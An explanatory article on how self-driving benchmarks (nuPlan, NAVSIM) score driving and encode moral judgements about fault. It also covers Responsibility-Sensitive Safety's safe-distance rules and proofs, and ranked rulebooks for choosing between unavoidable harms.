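### How nuPlan and NAVSIM keep score

Many researchers now compare driving models on shared benchmarks, whose scores contain their own tradeoffs. nuPlan's score for simulated driving multiplies some terms and averages others, so a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which extends the benchmark, lists the failures that produce a zero: severe collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and making extremely little progress. A car that stays parked on an open road therefore gets the same score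 as one that hits a pedestrian. Attempting the drive has a higher expected score than staying parked if there is any chance of completing it, however likely a crash is.

NAVSIM, a later benchmark built on nuPlan's data, moved progress into the average. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the model sees one real traffic scene and commits to a four-second trajectory, which the software then simulates. The first version's score is

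$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where *NC* stands for no at-fault collision, *DAC* for staying in the drivable area, *EP* for progress, *TTC* for time to collision and *C* for comfort. PDMS is short for Predictive Driver Model Score, after the rule-based planner that first used it.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second, extended version of the score, EPDMS, which has nine terms. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* still used EPDMS in November 2026.

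| Term | Role | Condition for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplied: 0, ½ or 1 | No collision that the rules attribute to the car |
| Drivable area | Multiplied: 0 or 1 | Every corner of the car stays on a lane, intersection or parking area |
| Driving direction | Multiplied: 0, ½ or 1 | Less than 2 m in any second against oncoming traffic; 6 m or more scores 0 |
| Traffic lights | Multiplied: 0 or 1 | No crossing on red |
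| Progress | Averaged, weight 5 | As far as a reference planner could safely go |
| Time to collision | Averaged, weight 5 | Always more than 0.9 seconds from impact |
| Lane keeping | Averaged, weight 2 | Never over 0.5 m off centre for more than 2 seconds |
| History comfort | Averaged, weight 2 | Smooth continuation of the recorded human driving |
| Extended comfort | Averaged, weight 2 | Little change between successive plans |

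On the benchmark's hardest scenes, the test has two stages. The software scores the model's first plan, then shows the model several artificial views from places where the car might have ended up. It averages the scores for these follow-up scenes, giving most weight to those nearest the car's actual endpoint, and multiplies the average by the first score. A model that scores 0.9 in both stages gets 0.81.

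### The moral judgements in the definitions

In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) treat a collision as the car's fault in three cases: it hits something stationary, its front hits anything, or its side makes contact while it is in an intersection or across several lanes. The car is not at fault if it is stopped or is hit from behind. This rule is practical because other road users in the first version of NAVSIM replay their recorded movements, so a car that brakes may be struck by one that cannot respond. But it also means a model is barely penalized for braking sharply in front of another driver.

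Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics* adapts the newer score for that open-source system and describes the fault test step by step. Under this test, if the car stays in its lane and its side brushes a cyclist riding in the same lane, the car is not at fault and the subscore remains 1. If the car has moved partly into the next lane to leave more room and still brushes the cyclist, the subscore is 0. The test assumes that whoever leaves a lane causes the collision, which makes sense for two cars but not for a car and a bicycle sharing one lane.

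*Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* (Koopman) criticises a similar use of blame in reports of real crashes. In one case, two robotaxis hit the same vehicle behind a tow truck, and the report attributed the crashes to the way the truck was towing it. A recall later fixed the problem. A benchmark applies its fault test mechanically, so no company can skew the result in its favour. Still, a score that ignores blameless crashes does not reward a model for avoiding the ones that a careful driver could have prevented.

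A driving score can penalize hitting an object less than hitting a person. In NAVSIM, one at-fault collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score, while hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces it to zero. Under Dauner and colleagues' definition, hitting two cones also reduces the score to zero. Autoware's version counts only the worst collision, so hitting any number of cones only halves the score.

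The collision term does not distinguish between a pedestrian and a parked car, or between a gentle bump and a fatal impact. Leaving the drivable area also scores zero, so a car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian scores no better than one that hits the pedestrian. A car that hits a single cone can still earn up to half the maximum score. Such choices are rare in NAVSIM's main dataset, because it excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8.

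The second version also uses the recorded human to waive penalties. According to the supplement to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), the model gets full marks for a term if the human scored zero on it in the same scene. The rule corrects labelling errors, such as a green light marked red, and allows sensible manoeuvres around obstacles. In the overtaking example, a car passing a cyclist at 30 km/h with its centre over the line covers more than 6 m in a second, so the whole score is zero unless the human driver also overtook this way instead of waiting behind the cyclist.

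Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may hide important failures, since people do not always drive safely. It can also hide failures the human did not make. If the human passed too close to a parked van, the model loses no points for coming too close to a cyclist in the same scene. The rule affects scores enough that *DriveFuture* (2026) labels those from before and after a correction to it as separate metrics.

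### When the score becomes the target

Developers also build benchmark scores into the models that the benchmarks are meant to compare. The winning model in NAVSIM's 2024 competition, which drew 143 teams, learned to predict the subscores of many possible trajectories. It chose one by combining those predictions with a measure of similarity to human driving. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a trajectory scorer trained with NAVSIM's default weights.

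Knox and colleagues' test applies to the score itself. In a single-stage scene on an open road, a parked car gets no marks for progress and full marks for everything else, which gives it 11/16 under the newer weights. A model that drives perfectly in 11 scenes out of 16 and crashes in the other five has the same average. Losing ten points of progress in every scene lowers the average as much as crashing in one scene out of 32. The scenes are short and difficult, so the ratios don't indicate crashes per kilometre, but a developer who optimises the average accepts these tradeoffs between progress and crashes.

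Multiplying by the collision term does not act as a hard constraint when the model can only estimate the probability of a collision. Suppose one trajectory has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a collision and an average of 0.90 on the other terms, while a second has a 97 per cent chance and an average of 0.95. The products are 0.891 and 0.922, so the planner chooses the second trajectory, which has three times the collision risk.

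In practice, optimising the score has also pushed some models towards caution. Cao and colleagues' March 2026 results for the hardest scenes include two models with opposite strengths:

| Model | No at-fault collision, stages 1 and 2 | Progress | Extended comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | 96.5, 79.8 | 84.4, 89.5 | 76.4, 66.7 | 31.9 |
| SimScale | 99.5, 94.5 | 69.6, 75.8 | 28.4, 43.2 | 53.2 |

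SimScale makes less progress and gives a rougher ride, but it scores far higher because it avoids more collisions and stays on the road more often. At this level of ability, the multiplied terms affect the score most.

As models improve, the incentive shifts toward progress. On the first version's test set, *Driving on Registers* lists a human score of 94.8, with perfect marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Apart from a tiny gain in comfort, a model can beat the human only by making more progress. It gains no points for leaving a cyclist more room than the time-to-collision threshold requires.

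The choice of weights may matter less than these examples suggest. When the benchmark's designers weighted the averaged terms equally, the top three entries in the 2024 competition kept their places. But they did not change the multiplied terms or the definition of fault, which contain most of the moral judgements.

### Learning from preferences

Designers can also ask people which of two driving clips they prefer and fit a reward to the answers. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B depends on the difference between their rewards:

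$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 73 per cent of people prefer a clip in which the car passes with an extra metre of space, and 88 per cent prefer one with ten seconds less waiting. The reward differences are then about 1 and 2. If reward rises steadily with waiting time saved, the extra metre is worth about five seconds, although nobody was asked how to trade space against time. A panel of cyclists might well produce a different tradeoff.

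Such comparisons cover ordinary driving, unlike the Moral Machine's votes on whom to hit, but clips convey rare risks poorly. A pass with a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision looks the same as a pass with none. If every clip ends safely, the answers also contain no direct information about how bad a collision would be, so the fitted reward has to extrapolate. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Their checks still help, since a designer can calculate the crash rate at which the learned reward favours driving.

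Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the driving model to make preferred trajectories more likely than rejected ones, without using a separate reward. *DriveDPO* (2025) applies it to driving and evaluates the result on NAVSIM, which has about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. The test uses the formula from NAVSIM's first version, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. People or a formula can supply the preferences. If a formula like NAVSIM's ranks the pairs, the model also learns the formula's definition of fault, including the exemption for brushing a cyclist within the lane.

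## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: safe distances and required responses

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits how a car may accelerate, brake and move sideways, rather than scoring trajectories. Any planner, hand-built or learned, can work within these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based them on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, usually after an accident, but a car needs numerical limits in advance.

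Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a car that never causes an accident, since other drivers can always crash into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation of the duty of care that matches how people understand it, doesn't make the car so timid that it blocks traffic, and lets engineers prove that the car complies. They had little faith in testing as a substitute for proof. By their estimate, showing through mileage alone that a car meets their target of one death per billion hours of driving would take 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software.

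They began with five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when someone is already in the way.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

The rest of RSS expresses its five principles mathematically. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each formal rule as a condition paired with a response. The car must be able to check the condition from present positions and speeds, without predicting anything. If the condition holds and the car carries out the response, no collision follows, provided that other road users also keep to the five principles.

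### The following distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The follower needs enough room to stop even if the lead car brakes hard. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the follower is accelerating when the lead car brakes, takes some time to respond, and then brakes less sharply than the lead car.

Let $v_r$ be the follower's speed and $v_f$ the lead car's. During the response time $\rho$, the follower accelerates at no more than $a$. It then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder, while the lead car brakes at no more than $b_{max}$.

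During the response time, the follower covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. A car that brakes at a steady rate *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The follower therefore covers a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{min}$, and the lead car covers $v_f^2/2b_{max}$. The safe distance is the follower's total minus the lead car's:

$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

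Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). During its response time of 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s². The lead car can brake at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The lead car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

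| Change to the example | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 |

Much of the distance comes from assuming that the lead car brakes twice as hard as the follower. A designer who commits the following car to braking harder can let it follow much more closely, but its passengers will have rougher stops.

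### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and the follower must then make a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at $b_{min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. The lead car's only duty is not to brake harder than $b_{max}$.

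The proof that a follower who does this never hits the lead car has two parts. The first concerns a single dangerous episode. When the gap crosses the threshold, it is still just long enough for the worst case. Hasuo considers the ways the two speeds can change and shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the follower stops. This is because the lead car brakes harder, so once the follower is faster, it stays faster until it stops. Checking the stopping points is therefore enough.

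The second part extends the result to a whole drive by induction. The follower may set off, whether at the start of the drive or after a stop, only when the gap is safe, so the first dangerous episode begins from a safe gap. An episode that begins this way contains no collision and ends with either a safe gap or a stationary follower. The next episode therefore also begins from a safe gap, so no episode contains a collision, however long the drive.

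On a busy road, the car calculates its limits separately for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest. With 20 vehicles nearby, this means 20 short calculations instead of one that covers every combination of their movements. The method works only because the duties never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if RSS also required a front car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, a car caught between a tailgater and a braking vehicle would have to accelerate and brake at once. They avoid this contradiction by giving the front car no such duty. Their division of responsibility is thus partly a mathematical convenience, although here it also matches what most drivers believe.

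The same argument shows that if every road user complied, and all the assumptions held, there would be no collisions at all.

### Cyclists, junctions and hidden road users

Vehicles collide only if they are close both along the road and across it, so RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are too small. The required response depends on which gap became too small last. If one of two cars driving side by side drifts towards the other, the last is the sideways gap, and the drifting car must stop moving sideways. RSS handles reckless cutting in this way.

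The safe sideways gap allows for both road users drifting towards each other during the response time and then correcting. Suppose a car passes a cyclist, both heading straight ahead, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and limits of 1 m/s² on drifting and correcting (invented figures). Each can use up 0.25 m, so the gap has to be 0.5 m plus a small allowance for wobble. If each could drift at 2 m/s² instead, the gap would have to be 1.5 m plus the allowance. Under NAVSIM's fault test, a car that stays in its lane and brushes a cyclist beside it is not at fault, but under RSS it is responsible if it kept moving towards the cyclist once the gap was unsafe and the response time had passed.

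When two vehicles meet head-on in the same lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. A car that has crossed the centre line to overtake a cyclist counts as going the wrong way.

At an intersection, a car without priority has to be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. Priority does not entitle a car to hit anyone, so if a vehicle has run a red light and is stuck in the intersection, a car with a green light must stop if it has enough room.

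Pedestrians have shorter safe distances because they can stop quickly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing pedestrian may accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds and then brake at the same rate, covering 50 cm. For someone running at 10 km/h they give roughly 15 m, but the following-distance formula gives only about 5 m with the parameters they cite. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must expect them to step out, but beside a fast road with a pavement, a car may assume that pedestrians will stay on the pavement.

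A car at a blind corner could never pull out if it had to allow for a hidden vehicle approaching at any speed. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay below a set speed and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not suddenly run out. The car must still approach slowly enough to respond safely to anyone who behaves as assumed.

In one of the paper's examples, a car on a highway follows another at a safe distance. The lead car swerves at the last moment to miss a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle. To be able to stop in time at 30 m/s, the follower would have to stay about 45 m behind the lead car, even with very strong brakes, and drivers often leave less. RSS permits the follower to assume that the lead car was keeping its own safe distance, so the follower is not responsible. The driver who swerved behaved improperly but was not in the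 crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible for the crash.

### Rule five

In another of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If she steps out when the car is too close and it hits her as a result, the car is not responsible.

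Rule five narrows this exemption. It applies when another road user has failed to respond properly and the car could still prevent the crash. The car assumes that the other road user will keep moving as they are now and looks for an evasive manoeuvre, one that avoids the collision and ends the danger. A manoeuvre is legal if it starts within the limits set by the car's proper responses to everyone else and never exceeds the general maximums for braking, acceleration and steering. If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must carry one out.

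With the braking figures from the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has a safe distance of about 35 m from someone standing in the road. If a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, gentle braking at 4 m/s² will not stop the car in time. Braking at 8 m/s² will stop it in 19 m if the car holds its speed during the response time, and because braking that hard is a legal manoeuvre here, the car has to do it.

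A car must make its required response even if a motorcyclist is following too closely. A front car may brake as hard as $b_{max}$, and the rider is responsible for keeping a safe distance. If the motorcyclist runs into the back of the car, RSS does not consider the car to have caused the accident. In RSS, causing an accident means breaking a duty to somebody, so the rule can still expose one person to harm while protecting another.

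RSS never permits a car to break a duty to one person in order to save someone else. Suppose five people step out against a red light, too close for the car to stop, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a sixth person who is standing where she is entitled to be. The swerve is illegal, so the car stays in its lane, no matter how many people swerving would save. The people Thomson asked, by contrast, would have let the trolley driver turn.

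When several legal manoeuvres exist, RSS does not rank them, so the planner can choose between braking and steering by comfort or any other cost. When none exists, as when the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, braking at 8 m/s² would still reduce the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 29 km/h, but rule five does not require it. As written, the definition counts a manoeuvre as evasive only if it avoids the collision altogether. Any sensible designer would add a requirement to brake, but it has to come from outside RSS, such as from a cost term for crash severity or the ranked rules of Censi and colleagues.

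RSS also doesn't specify what the car should do if two people step out at once and it can miss either but not both. It doesn't cover the Moral Machine's car with failed brakes, because every distance in RSS depends on the car being able to brake at $b_{min}$.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the central ones with KeYmaera X, a program for verifying proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion. They confirmed that the safe distances prevent collisions, both for cars following each other and for cars meeting head-on. They also proved that the distances are as short as possible, because if the cars start any closer together, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash.

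Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proofs do not carry over easily. Their model of motion also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the mathematics much harder. They also used the verified model to generate a monitor. In a simulation, the monitor detected a faulty controller that kept accelerating when it should already have begun the proper response.

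Response times make it harder to assign blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that when each car has its own response time, the moment at which an accident becomes attributable can differ between the two cars, and it is not obvious that such a moment always exists.

Proving that a self-driving car is safe is much harder than proving that two cars in one lane are, and Hasuo identifies two obstacles. A modern planner contains neural networks and numerical optimisers, so proving that it obeys RSS is very hard. A complete proof would also need a rule for every kind of driving situation, and each rule takes considerable work.

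As a workaround, he suggests leaving the complex planner unverified and adding a simple controller that only carries out proper responses. A switching module transfers control to the simple controller whenever an RSS condition is about to fail, and returns it to the planner once the condition is safely met. The complex planner could therefore be a learned driving model whose inner workings are unknown. The guarantee covers only situations for which rules exist, and in all others the car relies on the unverified planner.

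Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, verified such an arrangement for a car that has to pull over onto the hard shoulder. Keeping a safe distance is not enough, because a car that responds only to the vehicle ahead may never find a gap to change lanes. They add a goal to each rule, so the simple controller can complete the manoeuvre as well as avoid a crash. They assume that the surrounding vehicles hold a constant speed, which often isn't true in real traffic.

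### Who chooses the parameters

The proofs hold for a wide range of parameter values, so they are little help in choosing the values, which determine how cautious the car is. Suppose a lane is full of five-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s, each exactly at its safe distance. At the original example's safe distance of 40.4 m, about 1,590 cars pass any point in an hour. If the designer allows for a lead car that stops instantly, the safe distance rises to 65.4 m and the flow falls to about 1,020 cars an hour.

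The shorter distance allows some crashes. If a lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a follower that was 40.4 m behind and brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 23 km/h. Rule five requires the follower to brake harder if it can, but the proof no longer guarantees that the cars won't crash. Choosing 8 therefore means accepting some collisions so that more people can use the road. RSS moves the tradeoff between safety and delay out of the planner's weights and into a few physical quantities, which are much easier to inspect but which somebody still has to choose.

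Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameter values, because these define what every driver may assume about everyone else. Mobileye takes the same position in its current safety methodology and wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable. Its example is a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where the safest car would block traffic by crawling along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out. Leaving the choice to regulators seems right in principle, since the people who bear the risk have no say in a company's settings. It would also protect the company, because a car that kept to the official values could hardly be called careless.

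So far, most of the work on shared assumptions has taken place in an industry group. The engineering association IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and Hasuo describes the work towards it as a notable case of people advocating RSS. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that any safety model must consider, but it does not require RSS. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how to find values and ranges for the assumptions, which suggests that the main standard leaves much of that choice to developers.

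In a status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The group's eight voting members were then Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, all companies with a commercial interest in automated driving. None represented cyclists or pedestrians. Mobileye was not a voting member, but it may have been one of the group's four non-voting companies, which the report does not name. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend occasionally as observers.

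Mobileye still uses RSS and describes it as the basis of its vehicles' driving policy. In May 2026, Mobileye's *AV Safety* blog reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, had certified the company's safety approach for Level 4. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions without a human ready to take over. The certificate covers the whole approach, which does not necessarily mean that TÜV SÜD endorses particular RSS parameters.

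Several other safety models resemble RSS. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares it with a model based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. When the time to collision falls below a threshold, the car in that model brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay. A third model represents a careful and competent human driver, and a fourth, the Fuzzy Safety Model, allows gentle braking where the other three do not. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) compares a new method with all four. Control barrier functions, another formal approach, adjust each steering or braking command to keep the car within a set of states the designer has defined as safe. Nvidia's counterpart to RSS is the Safety Force Field, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*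 (2023) cites.

### Ice, brakes and faulty sensing

The safe distance depends on quantities that the car cannot determine exactly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, then Mobileye's owner, examines this problem. A car cannot measure how hard the vehicle in front can brake. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1*g* (9.8 m/s²), but that is already more than the 8 m/s² in the earlier example, and better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. The car's own braking is also uncertain, because brakes overheat and tyres wear. Even on the same stretch of road, the car in front may brake on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice.

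Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. In the rows below, the lead car brakes at 0.7*g* to 1*g*.

| Follower's braking | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0*g* | 40.5 |
| 0.4–0.5*g* | 70.3 |
| 0.1–0.3*g* | 338.2 |
| 0.05–0.1*g*, as on ice | 695.3 |

If the lead car can brake harder than 1*g*, the last figure rises to 727.2 m. A car must allow for ice to have any guarantee in winter, but the same allowance would make it useless on a summer motorway.

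Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula. It compares the two cars' stopping points, which is enough only if the lead car brakes harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the follower closes in by almost 1.9 m before its better brakes take effect, so the cars collide if the gap is any shorter than that. The original proof is not wrong, because it assumes that the lead car brakes harder, but a car with better brakes than the car ahead needs the corrected formula they supply.

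Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested using different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop this into a system that divides driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and they prove safety separately within each. The car estimates which set it is in from temperature, maps and the weather, and switches sets before it reaches a bridge that may have frozen. The car can still misjudge the conditions, and if it mistakes an icy road for a dry one, the proof for dry roads doesn't apply. But engineers can at least study that mistake separately.

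Recent research has mostly continued in this direction. *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises studies that fitted RSS parameters to recorded human driving and found that values matching the average driver may be too lax in bad conditions yet needlessly cautious in good ones. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenes, replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones closer to the physical limits, because the originals are deliberately conservative. The paper describes this conservatism as desirable in a car on the road.

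The response time can also change during a drive. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied cars that send some of their planning to a remote computer over a wireless link, which saves energy but adds delay. They introduced a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the slow remote planner but long enough for the car to switch back to its own, so the car prepares to switch. They report better safety than earlier methods in simulation and ran the system on a test car as a proof of concept. They tested when to use the remote computer and did not measure whether RSS itself prevents crashes in ordinary traffic.

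No choice of parameters helps if the car fails to detect a vehicle. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car that has not detected the vehicle ahead cannot be guaranteed to obey the first rule. Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem with its own failure rate. It uses one system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar, a laser sensor, so the car misses an object only if both systems do. If each system missed one object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object about once in 100 million. But heavy snow could affect both at once, which would make the true rate higher.

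### When fault and harm come apart

Even with perfect sensors and dry roads, compliance with RSS measures whether a car did its duty, not how much harm it was involved in. Mobileye's target for its driving policy is zero failures, where a failure is an accident that the car caused. A crash in which the car followed RSS therefore does not count against the target, however serious it is. Koopman's criticism of blame-free crash reports also applies here.

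The RSS definition of fault can also produce odd results. Suppose a child runs into the road and the lead driver stops by braking at 10 m/s², above the RSS limit of 8. If the car behind hits hers, she is responsible under RSS for braking too hard, although she may have saved the child's life. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues more generally that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and someone benefits. The paper proposes measuring causal responsibility instead, by how far one road user's movements reduce the options open to another.

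Fault still has advantages as a basis for design. It lets road users rely on each other, and without that reliance no car could pass another in the next lane. It also gives manufacturers a clear boundary for liability, and Hasuo regards the lack of one as a major obstacle to introducing self-driving cars widely. But the company that proposed this boundary sells self-driving systems that the boundary would protect, which is a good reason for someone else to set the parameters. Whoever sets them, a court may place the boundary elsewhere.

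RSS only sets limits, so a designer can follow it to avoid fault and also make the planner more careful to reduce harm. The car that approaches the crossing at 50 km/h complies with RSS and needs 19 m to stop when it brakes hard. If people often cross there against the light, slowing to 30 km/h would shorten the stop to 8.5 m and spare some of them. RSS allows the car to slow down but does not require it, so the planner's costs determine whether it does.

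## Ranked rules instead of weighted sums

A designer who follows RSS still needs a way to choose among the trajectories it permits, or among bad ones when it permits none. Censi and colleagues proposed ranking driving rules by priority, so that designers don't have to measure a collision and a bumpy ride in the same unit.

### What a rulebook contains

A rulebook compares outcomes, which include the movements of everyone in the scene. Each rule is a function that gives an outcome zero if it obeys the rule and a higher number the worse it breaks the rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car speeds, perhaps multiplied by how far its top speed exceeds the limit. If the rule instead gave 1 to any speeding, a car that had to speed for one second would score no worse if it sped for an hour.

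The rulebook also ranks the rules. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or the designer can leave their order open. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an open order.

The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* breaks worse, there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ that *x* breaks less:

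$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the result is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares options by the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up to an obstacle in its lane (1 means that the trajectory breaks the rule):

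| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them in no set order. Trajectory a is then the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not determine whether b is better than c. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers.

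### Refining the rules

A planner has to pick one trajectory in the end, so somebody has to fill the gaps. Censi and colleagues allow three operations.

Priority refinement ranks rules whose relative order was left open. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, trajectory b is best, and if clearance ranks higher, trajectory c is. In a test of both orders on a planner overtaking a stationary vehicle, the car stayed in its lane and passed close by when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the line to leave more room when clearance ranked higher.

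Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by taking their weighted sum. A rulebook can therefore still contain weighted sums, but only of rules that the designer considers equally important.

Augmentation adds a new rule at the bottom of the ranking, where it can only break ties left by the other rules. A new rule at the top could overturn any existing preference.

Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Countries could therefore base their national rulebooks on an international one and add their own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

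Because each rule measures how bad a violation is, no outcome is treated as infeasible. When a collision is unavoidable, the planner can still choose a slower collision over a faster one.

### The unavoidable-collision experiment

Censi and colleagues staged such a case for the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, set up for driving on the left. They made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1.0 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and they limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². To stop, it needed

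$$\frac{9.5^2}{2 \times 3.5} \approx 12.9 \text{ m}$$

That is more than the gap even if the other vehicles stand still. They keep approaching during the 2.7 seconds the car takes to stop, so it would need about 15.6 m.

The planner measured each collision by the car's expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. If the car braked in a straight line, it would hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4.1 m/s. If swerving added one metre (an invented figure), the impact speed would fall to about 3.4 m/s, with a third less kinetic energy.

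The researchers then split the collision rule in two, ranking collisions that are the car's fault above those caused by a third party. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. They say the ranking fully captures the concept of RSS, although it takes the attribution of fault as given, while RSS works that out in detail.

Here the planner encodes a choice between unavoidable harms. In the first version, the car hits someone who is driving correctly. In the second, it avoids that driver but hits someone in the wrong lane, with a harder impact. The planner has no information about the age or number of people in either vehicle.

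The test was also highly artificial. Vehicles do not appear from nowhere, and many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, which would have stopped the car in 5.6 m without hitting anyone.

Under this strict ranking, any at-fault collision counts as worse than any blameless one, so the planner would choose a blameless crash at 15 m/s over an at-fault scrape at walking pace. A designer could prevent this by ranking a rule against severe injury above both collision rules.

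### Who should set the priorities

Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They add in a disclaimer that the functionality they describe does not necessarily represent current or future products of nuTonomy, its parent company Aptiv or their partners.

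They put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion. They think national and global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, rather than leaving the choice to engineers.

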